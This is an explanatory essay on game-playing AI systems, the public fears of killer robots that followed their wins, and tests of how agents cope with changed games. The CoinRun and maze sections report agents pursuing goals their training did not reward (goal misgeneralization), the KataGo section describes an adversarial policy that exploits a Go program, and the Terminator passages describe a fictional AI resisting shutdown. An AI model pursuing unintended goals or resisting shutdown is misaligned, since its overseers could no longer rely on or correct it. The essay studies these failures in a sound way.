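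AlphaZero has a single network that produces both the move probabilities and the value. Before each move in training it runs 800 simulations, using a search like AlphaGo's. After the game, training reduces an error made up of two parts (plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large):

error = (z − v)² − π · log p

The first part compares the network's prediction, v, with the result, z. If the network predicted +0.2 for a position and the program then lost, which counts as −1, this part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the network's prediction for such positions. The second part compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, π. If the network gave a move 30% but the search used 480 of its 800 simulations on it, training pushes the 30% towards 60%.

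This works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate the search, the improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew two and lost eight. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

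The size of AlphaZero's chess win may overstate its advantage, because Stockfish was limited to a fixed one minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero relied much more on choosing which positions to examine, as human masters do.

AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but each trained network could play only one of them. The networks could not be swapped between games because their inputs and outputs differed in size. The chess network took in an 8-by-8 board and chose among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network took in a 19-by-19 board and chose among 362. After 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero still had to start shogi with random moves. People also supplied the rules of each game, which the search used to work out the result of every move.

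### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

Dota 2 is an online battle game between two teams of five. Unlike board games such as Go, it is played in real time, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Each team defends a base and wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold to buy equipment. Columns of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy.

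OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, began with a one-against-one version of Dota 2 that some tournaments use. On 11 August 2017 its bot beat Danil Ishutin, a former world champion known as Dendi, 2–0 on stage at the game's annual championship. OpenAI announced the same day, in *Dota 2* (2017), that the bot had learned from scratch by playing against itself, without imitating people or searching through possible future moves.

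Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explained that the bot received data about the heroes, creeps and nearby terrain from the game's software instead of reading the screen. The designers intended this data to match what a person could see. The bot earned reward for winning and for simpler things such as staying healthy and striking the final blow against creeps. The team gave it an approved list of a few dozen equipment plans and trained one opening manoeuvre separately. OpenAI described the process as self-play with small amounts of "coaching".

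Irpan (2017), a machine-learning researcher, pointed out the next day in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the bot most likely knew how to play only one hero, Shadow Fiend, against another Shadow Fiend. It would have needed to understand only that character, and not the hundred or so others. Irpan did not count this against the work, since it makes sense to try the easier problem first.

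Within those limits the bot improved quickly. In early June it beat a tester rated above only 15% of players, and by 10 August it had beaten Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0. But on 7 August a professional called Pajkatt had won one of his three games by buying an item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot had never practised against that tactic, so OpenAI added it to the training.

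At the championship, OpenAI let the public try to beat the bot any way they could, and people played more than 1,000 games. Some winners repeatedly lured the creeps into chasing them around the map until the bot lost its tower. Others bought two items that made them much faster at the start and used the speed to get an early kill. A few very skilled players won by hitting the bot with several well-aimed attacks in the first minutes. OpenAI acknowledged that situations very different from those it had trained on could still confuse the bot.

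### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the team game. In June 2018 OpenAI said the system was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. That month it won two of three games against an amateur team rated at about the 93rd percentile of players, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). It could not yet beat the best teams, and in August it lost both its exhibition games at the championship.

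Training continued, with interruptions, until April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report 180 days of training over ten months. At the June 2018 rate, that would be more than 32,000 years of play.

Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the game and acted on every fourth frame, making about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in chess. The network did not use tree search. Only winning really matters, but the result comes much too late to be a good guide to any one decision. OpenAI therefore gave 5 points for a win and smaller rewards during the game, such as 2.25 to 4.5 points for destroying a tower and 0.006 for each piece of gold, and deducted 1 point for dying. In a small experiment without the extra rewards,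 the program still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent but needed much more practice.

The rewards also had to teach the heroes to cooperate. OpenAI used a setting called team spirit, τ, which shares out rewards between teammates:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and each of the others receives 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. In training, τ started at 0.3 so that each hero could learn which of its own actions had earned points, and it rose to 1 as the heroes became more skilled.

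On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. They played a reduced version of Dota 2 in which players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI used simple hand-written rules to buy equipment, decide the order in which heroes improved their abilities and control the courier that carries items. To choose heroes before the match, it applied minimax, the method in Shannon's chess paper, to the network's estimates of each line-up's chance of winning.

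The fairness of the contest is debatable. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than the 250 or so a person typically takes to react to something they see. It may have gained more from receiving all the available information at every step, while people have to click around the map and menus to find it. Berner and colleagues thought this did not significantly distort the comparison.

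OpenAI accepted that one match against champions does not prove a broad understanding of the game. From 18 to 21 April it let the public play OpenAI Five online, to see whether unusual tactics would reliably beat the system. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that players abandoned, but excluding them lowers the figure only to 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once. The public therefore found far fewer weaknesses than in the 2017 bot, though it had only four days to look.

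Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game during training, and OpenAI modified the network more than twenty times rather than start again. OpenAI switched the network to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG. This was a limited kind of transfer, between versions of the same game. OpenAI then trained a new network from scratch on the final version, and within two months it was winning over 98% of its games against the original.

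In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands an army without seeing everything the opponent does. It learned partly from recordings of human games and partly by playing in a league of agents, some of which trained to beat certain others.

Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any continuous two-team contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if computers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once. Real battles don't meet that condition, because nobody has an exact simulator of one.

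| System | What it observed | What earned reward | Practice | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player, DQN (2013) | The last four screen pictures | Increases in the score | 10 million frames per game | Match people at games that need long plans; carry skill to a new game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | The whole Go board | Winning | Human games, then self-play | Play any other game |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The whole board and recent moves | Winning; a draw counted as zero | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | Use what it had learned in one game to play another |
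| OpenAI's one-against-one bot (2017) | Game data, not the screen | Winning, health, final blows on creeps | Self-play over several months | Play in a team; probably play any hero but Shadow Fiend |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | About 16,000 numbers from the game | Winning, gold, destroyed buildings, survival and others | 180 days, at roughly 180 years of play a day | Play the other 100 heroes; choose its own equipment |

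## Why victories at Go and Dota 2 revived talk of killer robots

AlphaGo could only play Go, and OpenAI's 2017 bot could probably play only one Dota 2 hero, yet both victories prompted new warnings about machines that might dominate or kill people.

The public had been hearing such warnings for two years before the match with Lee Sedol. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The same year Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared building AI to summoning a demon. He later gave $10 million for work on keeping AI safe. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Cecilia Tilli, writing in Slate's *Killer Robots?* (2016), recalled that Deep Blue's victory and the 2011 quiz-show victory of IBM's Watson had raised similar fears. She thought 2016 was different because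 AlphaGo's win followed a year full of predictions about AI, both good and bad.

### AlphaGo in the news

On 12 March 2016 AlphaGo won the match with its third straight victory. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reported for the news agency AFP that experts saw the result as a reason to keep AI under human control. The article included a picture of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons that began in London in 2013. It also quoted an earlier warning from Hawking that clever computers might one day subdue people with "weapons we cannot even understand".

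Le Roux's experts disagreed. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley researcher who has revived Wiener's warning about purposes, said faster progress made the question of the long-term outcome more urgent. Anders Sandberg of Oxford said the match was not the beginning of the end of humanity, at least if people chose to aim for safe AI. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, saw no reason to speak of fears and hoped for advances in health and space exploration.

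The British Science Association published a poll in the week the match ended. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, shortened the first result to a fear that AI "will destroy humanity", which is stronger than the poll's wording. The poll came out too soon to be good evidence of the match's effect. Conn's evidence for that effect was news reports that many people in South Korea, where the match took place, had become more afraid of AI.

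Several researchers replied that AlphaGo's win was a narrow feat. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, described the public's reasoning as "if it can beat a world champion it can do anything", but said that AlphaGo's technique was not broadly applicable and that general AI was still a long way off. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, who reported these remarks in Gulf News' *Master of Go, but can it win elsewhere?*, added that Go players can see the whole game and wondered how a computer would cope with bluffing at poker. Ten months later, the program Libratus beat four poker professionals, but it could play only poker.

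Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher, told Conn that the match was a sign that AI was advancing faster than even many experts had expected. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology and published Conn's article. She said AlphaGo had made a large advance by combining two existing techniques, reinforcement learning and tree search, so general AI might require fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed.

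Krakovna and Etzioni were partly talking about different things. AlphaGo was a narrow program, as Etzioni said, but its methods were less narrow. According to an article in The Conversation, most of its learning components were general-purpose modules, and some closely resembled image-analysis software. AlphaZero supported Krakovna's point in December 2017, when it mastered three games with one learning method. But she had said only that fewer breakthroughs might be needed, not that a Go program was dangerous. Conn found that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead soon to the destruction of humanity.

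Some of the people offering reassurance had funding to lose. Tilli reported that many computer scientists were reluctant to discuss the dangers because they feared that alarmed politicians would cut their funding. Others depended on money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had good reason not to talk about killer robots. Their arguments could still be right, and the best of them can be checked without trusting anybody. After AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, said in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* that few real tasks allow unlimited self-play in a perfect simulator. He called the idea that AI threatens humankind "rather far-fetched" and said that "Terminator" scenarios distracted people from the effects of automation on jobs.

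### Musk, Dota 2 and North Korea

OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 match in August 2017 was staged like a boxing match. According to CNN, the human player, Danil Ishutin, came out in a hooded white robe, punching the air. Bodyguards escorted his opponent, a device the size of a pizza box in a silky black robe, to the stage. CNN's report began by saying the program had "annihilated" its human competition, and by the fifth sentence it mentioned Musk's wish to stop AI from becoming the death of humanity.

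That evening Musk, one of OpenAI's main backers, wrote on Twitter that people who were not concerned about AI safety should be, because it posed "Vastly more risk than North Korea". North Korea had tested two intercontinental missiles the month before. GeekWire (2017) collected his messages and some replies. Reza Zadeh, a machine-learning researcher, answered that AI alone would not be dangerous for the foreseeable future but AI combined with weapons might be, so governments should regulate the weapons. Musk wanted them to regulate AI itself, as they do cars, planes, food and drugs. Another user asked how anyone could regulate something that a lone hacker might write in a garage. Musk replied that this kind of AI needed a team of the world's best researchers and massive computing resources.

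Musk also claimed that OpenAI had beaten the world's best players at a game "vastly more complex" than chess or Go. That fairly describes the full five-against-five game, but the bot had played the much simpler one-against-one version. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, called the win a step towards more general systems that could learn messy real-world tasks such as surgery.

Musk's warning was about future AI, and the match added very little evidence for it. The bot could not handle some of the tricks that members of the public tried on it at the same championship. People still connected the match with his warning, and at least four causes help explain why.

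### Judging a program as if it were a person

Etzioni's remark about world champions describes the habit of inferring broad ability from one skill, which works well with people. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. We can safely assume that a human Go champion can also read, shop, cross a road and follow an argument.

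Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, argued in a 2017 essay on errors in predicting AI that people infer a machine's competence from its performance as they would a person's. The inference is usually right for people but often badly wrong for machines. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, a listener can safely assume that the speaker also knows roughly what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. A program that produces the same caption may have none of this knowledge.

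Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described two related errors in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first is to treat every success at a narrow task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Mitchell borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who said this was like thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The second is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Go is very hard for people, so a program that wins at it seems to have reached the highest level of intelligence, but AlphaGo's designers would have found it much harder to build a program that plays charades, a game children enjoy.

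Experts have made the same mistake. Deep Blue disproved the old belief that a chess champion would need general intelligence, but people then assumed the same about Go.

Krakovna's argument does not depend on this habit, because she reasoned from how AlphaGo worked. Someone can accept everything Brooks and Mitchell wrote and still think that a general learning method will eventually produce general ability. Brooks and Mitchell rule out a different inference, that a program that beat the champion could do anything a champion could do.

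### Contests that look like war

When a machine beats a person at a game, the result is easy to describe as a defeat for humanity. Garry Kasparov wrote in 2010 that some people had taken his loss to Deep Blue as "a symbol of mankind's submission before the computer", a line Hiltzik quoted in his article on AlphaGo.

Dota 2 resembles war more closely than Go does, because its armed characters kill one another and destroy a base. GeekWire ended its report on the 2017 match by saying that bots able to beat people at such games might seem "a little too close for comfort". Players added to this impression, as when Ishutin called his opponent "scary" during the match.

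Machines have beaten people at many other mental tasks without causing such alarm. According to the guest article in Scientific American, computers had stored 13 trillion digits of pi, compared with a human record of 70,000, and could multiply 858 trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers in the time the best person needed for ten. These tasks don't involve defeating an opponent, and nobody seems to have taken the records as a military threat. This suggests that the alarm may come from seeing a machine defeat an opponent, but the comparison isn't a proper test, because memorising digits is also much less impressive than playing Go.

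Newspapers had also linked robots with weapons long before AlphaGo. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) studied coverage in *The New York Times* and found that in the 1950s it associated robots mostly with military uses, especially guided missiles. "Space weapons" was one of the subjects most closely tied to AI in the late 1980s, as was chess in the late 1990s. Long-time readers would have seen machines linked with both weapons and games.

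### What a surprise does to forecasts

Le Roux reported that, until five months before the match, most people in the field thought mastery of Go was at least ten years away. When experts are wrong by that much, it is natural to doubt their predictions about the next milestone and to think that general AI might also arrive ten years early.

This is the most reasonable of the four causes. Russell gave a careful version of the conclusion when he told AFP that existing methods had proved "even more powerful than we first thought". Krakovna also started from the early date in her argument about missing breakthroughs.

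How much the surprise should change anyone's mind depends on why the forecast failed. Russell told Conn that AlphaGo's design was not radically new and combined mostly decades-old techniques with more computing power. Researchers had assumed that these techniques would not be enough, and that a program would have to break the board into parts, analyse each one and combine the results, as a person does. Russell had hoped for such a program because an AI would probably have to deal with the real world in a similar way.

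AlphaGo won without the human-like reasoning that people had supposed Go required. One explanation is that the old techniques were stronger than anyone had realised, which would bring other difficult tasks closer. Another is that Go needed less of this reasoning than people thought, which would reveal more about Go than about AI. The win fits both explanations equally well, and only tests on tasks without a perfect simulator could show which is right.

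AI has also progressed more slowly than forecast. The computer chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted arrived about thirty years late. Newspapers report a success that comes early, but they don't keep reporting that a predicted machine has still not appeared. People who judge forecasts by the surprises they remember therefore tend to think that progress always comes early.

### How much of the fear comes from films

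None of these causes explains why people imagined an armed uprising rather than, for example, a machine that took over the economy. The obvious explanation is that they had seen armed uprisings in films. Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave of Cambridge University have noted that British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19% of respondents had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

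Opponents of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had accused it of scaremongering with its name, so Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether film-like language frightens people. She asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets, as she describes in Duck of Minerva. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons either way, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

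Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the influence of films in a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority. They gave everyone a list of successful films and television series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. A random half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. If films drive public opinion, the first group should have been more hostile to the weapons.

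Young and Carpenter found that asking about films first did not make respondents as a whole more opposed to autonomous weapons. The label "killer robots" again made no significant difference. But people who had seen a great deal of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and the gap was wider when the film questions came first. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

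The result is strong evidence against the claim that a slogan or a brief reminder of a film creates the public's dislike of these weapons. It is weaker evidence about films in general. Most respondents had been seeing killer robots on screen for decades, and we cannot tell from a few survey questions what they would have thought otherwise. People who watch many of these films may also have differed from others before they saw them. The experiment concerned weapons, so it did not test whether films make people think of a machine uprising when they hear about a Go match.

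*Scary Robots*, a survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, came closer to that idea. Its 1,078 respondents, weighted to represent the United Kingdom, rated how likely each of eight hopes and fears for AI was, and how they felt about it, on scales from 1 to 10. The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as "likely" or "excited" and 1 to 3 as "unlikely" or "concerned".

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely | Concerned | Excited |
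|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| Make computers more powerful than people ("Uprising") | 44% | 30% | 16% | 45% | 7% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 7% | 34% | 17% |
| Become better company than other people | 20% | 18% | 25% | 51% | 8% |
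| Let people live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 30% | 11% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

Almost twice as many people thought an "Uprising" likely as thought it unlikely. The name is misleading because respondents saw only the statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, with no mention of robots, violence or disobedience. Someone who expected computers to make most business decisions could have agreed with it. So at most 30% of respondents, and probably fewer, expected anything like a Terminator scenario.

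Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who did so, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People don't always remember where an idea came from, so films may have influenced many more. But a simple media effect doesn't easily explain why fewer people in lower-income groups had heard of the "Uprising" idea (39%, compared with 47% of better-off people). Cave and colleagues found this surprising because tabloids often use Terminator pictures.

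Many people learn about AI from films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, in which 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Slightly more mentioned social media (45%) and television reports (42%), while only 13% mentioned using AI products themselves. One Australian wrote that AI could be something amazing or "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". But about 30% of answers from Australia, Canada, the United States and France expressed worry, compared with 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. Hollywood films reach all these countries, so local experience of technology and local news probably matter too. Kelley and colleagues caution that respondents in India may have given more positive answers out of politeness.

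News coverage of AI has been less gloomy than its pictures suggest. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism and mark specific hopes and fears. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Kelley and colleagues cite a second analysis of news coverage that also found no negative bias.

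The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI, however, grew to more than three times its 1980s level. The same trend appeared in comments on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The newspaper data included only 231 such mentions in thirty years, and a single rater's vote was enough to count a paragraph. The newspaper's association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, around the release of *Terminator 2*, but the fear of losing control grew most after 2009, when AI was improving quickly and well-known scientists had begun to issue warnings. This timing suggests that films gave people a picture of the danger before they had other reasons to worry. The study covered only the text of articles, so it would have missed a Terminator photograph printed with an optimistic article.

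### The dispute over the comparison

People who disagree about whether to compare AI with *The Terminator* mostly agree that AlphaGo was nothing like Skynet. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called the *Terminator* comparison "completely misleading" in an interview, *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator* (Gardels, 2024). He credited Hollywood with drawing attention to AI early, but thought its films made people complacent, because people who see no robot rebellion conclude that everything is fine.

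Harari himself fears "AI bureaucrats" that would make decisions inside banks, armies and hospitals. He compared them to a tax lawyer, who would be helpless among lions on the savannah but has great power inside the legal system. Such programs would not need to build factories or robot armies, because people would have installed them in institutions that already had power. People could not simply switch them off without shutting down the institutions too. Harari supported this by saying that present AI was narrow and that AlphaGo could not bake a cookie. That description was already incomplete in 2024, when a single large language model could translate, write programs and answer legal questions, but his argument about institutions does not depend on AI being narrow.

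Many people who worry about AI destroying humanity dislike the comparison for a different reason. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories of robots that loathe humanity had damaged the field by making its concerns sound ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a Terminator picture on every article.

The anonymous blogger skluug (2022) answered them both in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, pointing out that Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it classes all people as a threat, and in the second it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. The indifferent machine that serious writers describe is therefore closer to the films than they admit. The blogger reduced the danger to two claims found in both the films and the serious literature, that people may build an AI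 more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The blogger thought denying the resemblance was dishonest and also bad tactics, since listeners will notice it anyway when they hear about machines wiping out humanity.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up the argument a month later in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thought the useful part of the story was about Skynet rather than the android who fills most of the screen time. It happens off screen, when people give a system control of nuclear weapons and discover too late that they cannot stop it. He also thought the films were right that blowing up one company does not prevent Skynet, because rival armed forces will keep building such systems. He dismissed the objection that robots still move badly, since a system does not need a body to launch a missile.

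Yglesias and skluug are right that the films illustrate two of the five conditions well: a machine's access to force and its ability to keep going when people try to stop it. But a story can show how a disaster might happen without making it more likely. *Against most AI risk analogies* argues more broadly that people mistake analogies for arguments and come away with the false impression that somebody has a specific, credible model of future AI. Neither the films nor the Go match is evidence of whether a real system would turn against its operators.

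Researchers have done little direct testing of the practical claims on either side. Young and Carpenter found that the keenest science-fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, which counts somewhat against Harari's point about complacency. Yglesias admitted he was not sure wider public awareness would help. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) reported a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction were the least effective at mobilising people in every demographic group, and messages about risks to jobs and children worked best. The extinction messages were not necessarily about films, but the result suggests that invoking Skynet may not be a good way to win support.

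## What happened when the game was changed, 2017 to 2025

Brooks and Mitchell argued that success at one task reveals much less about a machine than about a person. From 2017, researchers began to measure the difference by training a program on a game, changing something in the game, and having the program play again without further training. A program that had learned how the game works, and not just which actions had worked before, should have coped with a small change.

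### Small changes to Atari games

Kansky, Silver and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, tried this with Breakout in *Schema Networks* (2017). DQN had scored more than five times as much as a human expert at the game. They tested A3C, a newer learning method. After A3C had learned their standard version, they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, put a wall in the middle of the screen, or made the bricks reappear in new places. In a fourth version there were no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

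They compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network, which learned rules of cause and effect and used them to plan. The table gives average scores.

| Change to the game | A3C, given the picture | A3C, also given data on objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle slightly higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
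| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard game, so moving the paddle did not lower its score. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the table doesn't show how much worse A3C did after the change. A3C was also trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with DQN's 10 million. The experiment is better evidence that a program can cope with such changes than that A3C had mastered Breakout and then failed when the game changed.

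A larger study later filled both gaps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used agents with 200 million frames of practice, about five weeks at the console's normal speed, and measured their scores before and after each change. Most of the changes made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

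Every method Blüml and colleagues tested scored lower across the changed games as a whole. Pong shows one reason. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and earlier research had found that agents used that paddle to work out where the ball was. When Blüml's team froze the paddle as the ball flew towards the agent, the agent lost this clue, although the ball was still visible.

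About 130 people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a changed version. On average, people did better on the changed version than on the original in 13 of the games. They did slightly worse on the changed Bank Heist and clearly worse on the changed Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents' performance dropped even more. IMPALA, one of the strongest learning methods in the study, lost more than half its score on the changed versions of 10 of the 15 games.

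The comparison exaggerates the usual gap, because the researchers picked games on which most agents were already known to do badly. IMPALA's average over the wider set of changed games also stayed above human expert level. People's lifelong knowledge of roads and parked cars doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the agents lacked the very ability to apply knowledge from elsewhere.

### How many levels a program needs

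A program that has practised on one fixed game may fail when the game changes because it has seen too little variety. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much variety is enough. They wrote CoinRun, a simple platform game that can generate practically unlimited levels. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right.

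The team trained some agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, giving each agent 256 million time steps of practice. It then tested them on levels they had never seen. Some agents used the kind of network that DQN used, and others used a larger one from IMPALA. The figures are percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | DQN's network: practised levels | DQN's network: new levels | Larger network: practised levels | Larger network: new levels |
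|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels could solve nearly all of them and still fail a third of the time on new levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues did not test people, but few people would need thousands of levels to learn to run to a coin. More training levels did close the gap, and a better network needed far fewer of them. In a separate test with mazes, the larger network, with a memory added, had to train on about 128,000 mazes before it solved 99% of new ones.

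### The coin that moved

The new levels in that study still had the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels like these, then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it had learned to go right, and it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

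The agent might instead have learned to head for the wall behind the coin's usual position. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. They found it in other games too. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. A third was rewarded for opening chests with keys. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

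Wiener had worried that a machine's makers would choose the wrong score. Here the score was right, because only the coin earned points, but the agent still learned to do something other than get the coin.

Two later papers repeated the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the misplaced coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up without looking for it.

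Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the other replication, varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But in the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In both games, the researchers had to know what the agent had got wrong before they could choose how to vary the levels.

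### Beating a Go champion by playing badly

The Atari and CoinRun agents were not outstanding players by AlphaGo's standards, so they might have failed because they were not yet good enough. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is far better than any human professional. It learned by self-play with a method like AlphaZero's. Its opponents can only place stones or pass, so little that is strange can happen in a game.

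In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The resulting program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo's search ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting well beyond human strength. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs could beat the program, because it played Go poorly and had beaten KataGo by exploiting one large weakness.

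The attack gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's value network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

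Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. So OpenAI Five's few losses to the public don't show that it had few weaknesses. A program trained to look for them might have found more.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move.

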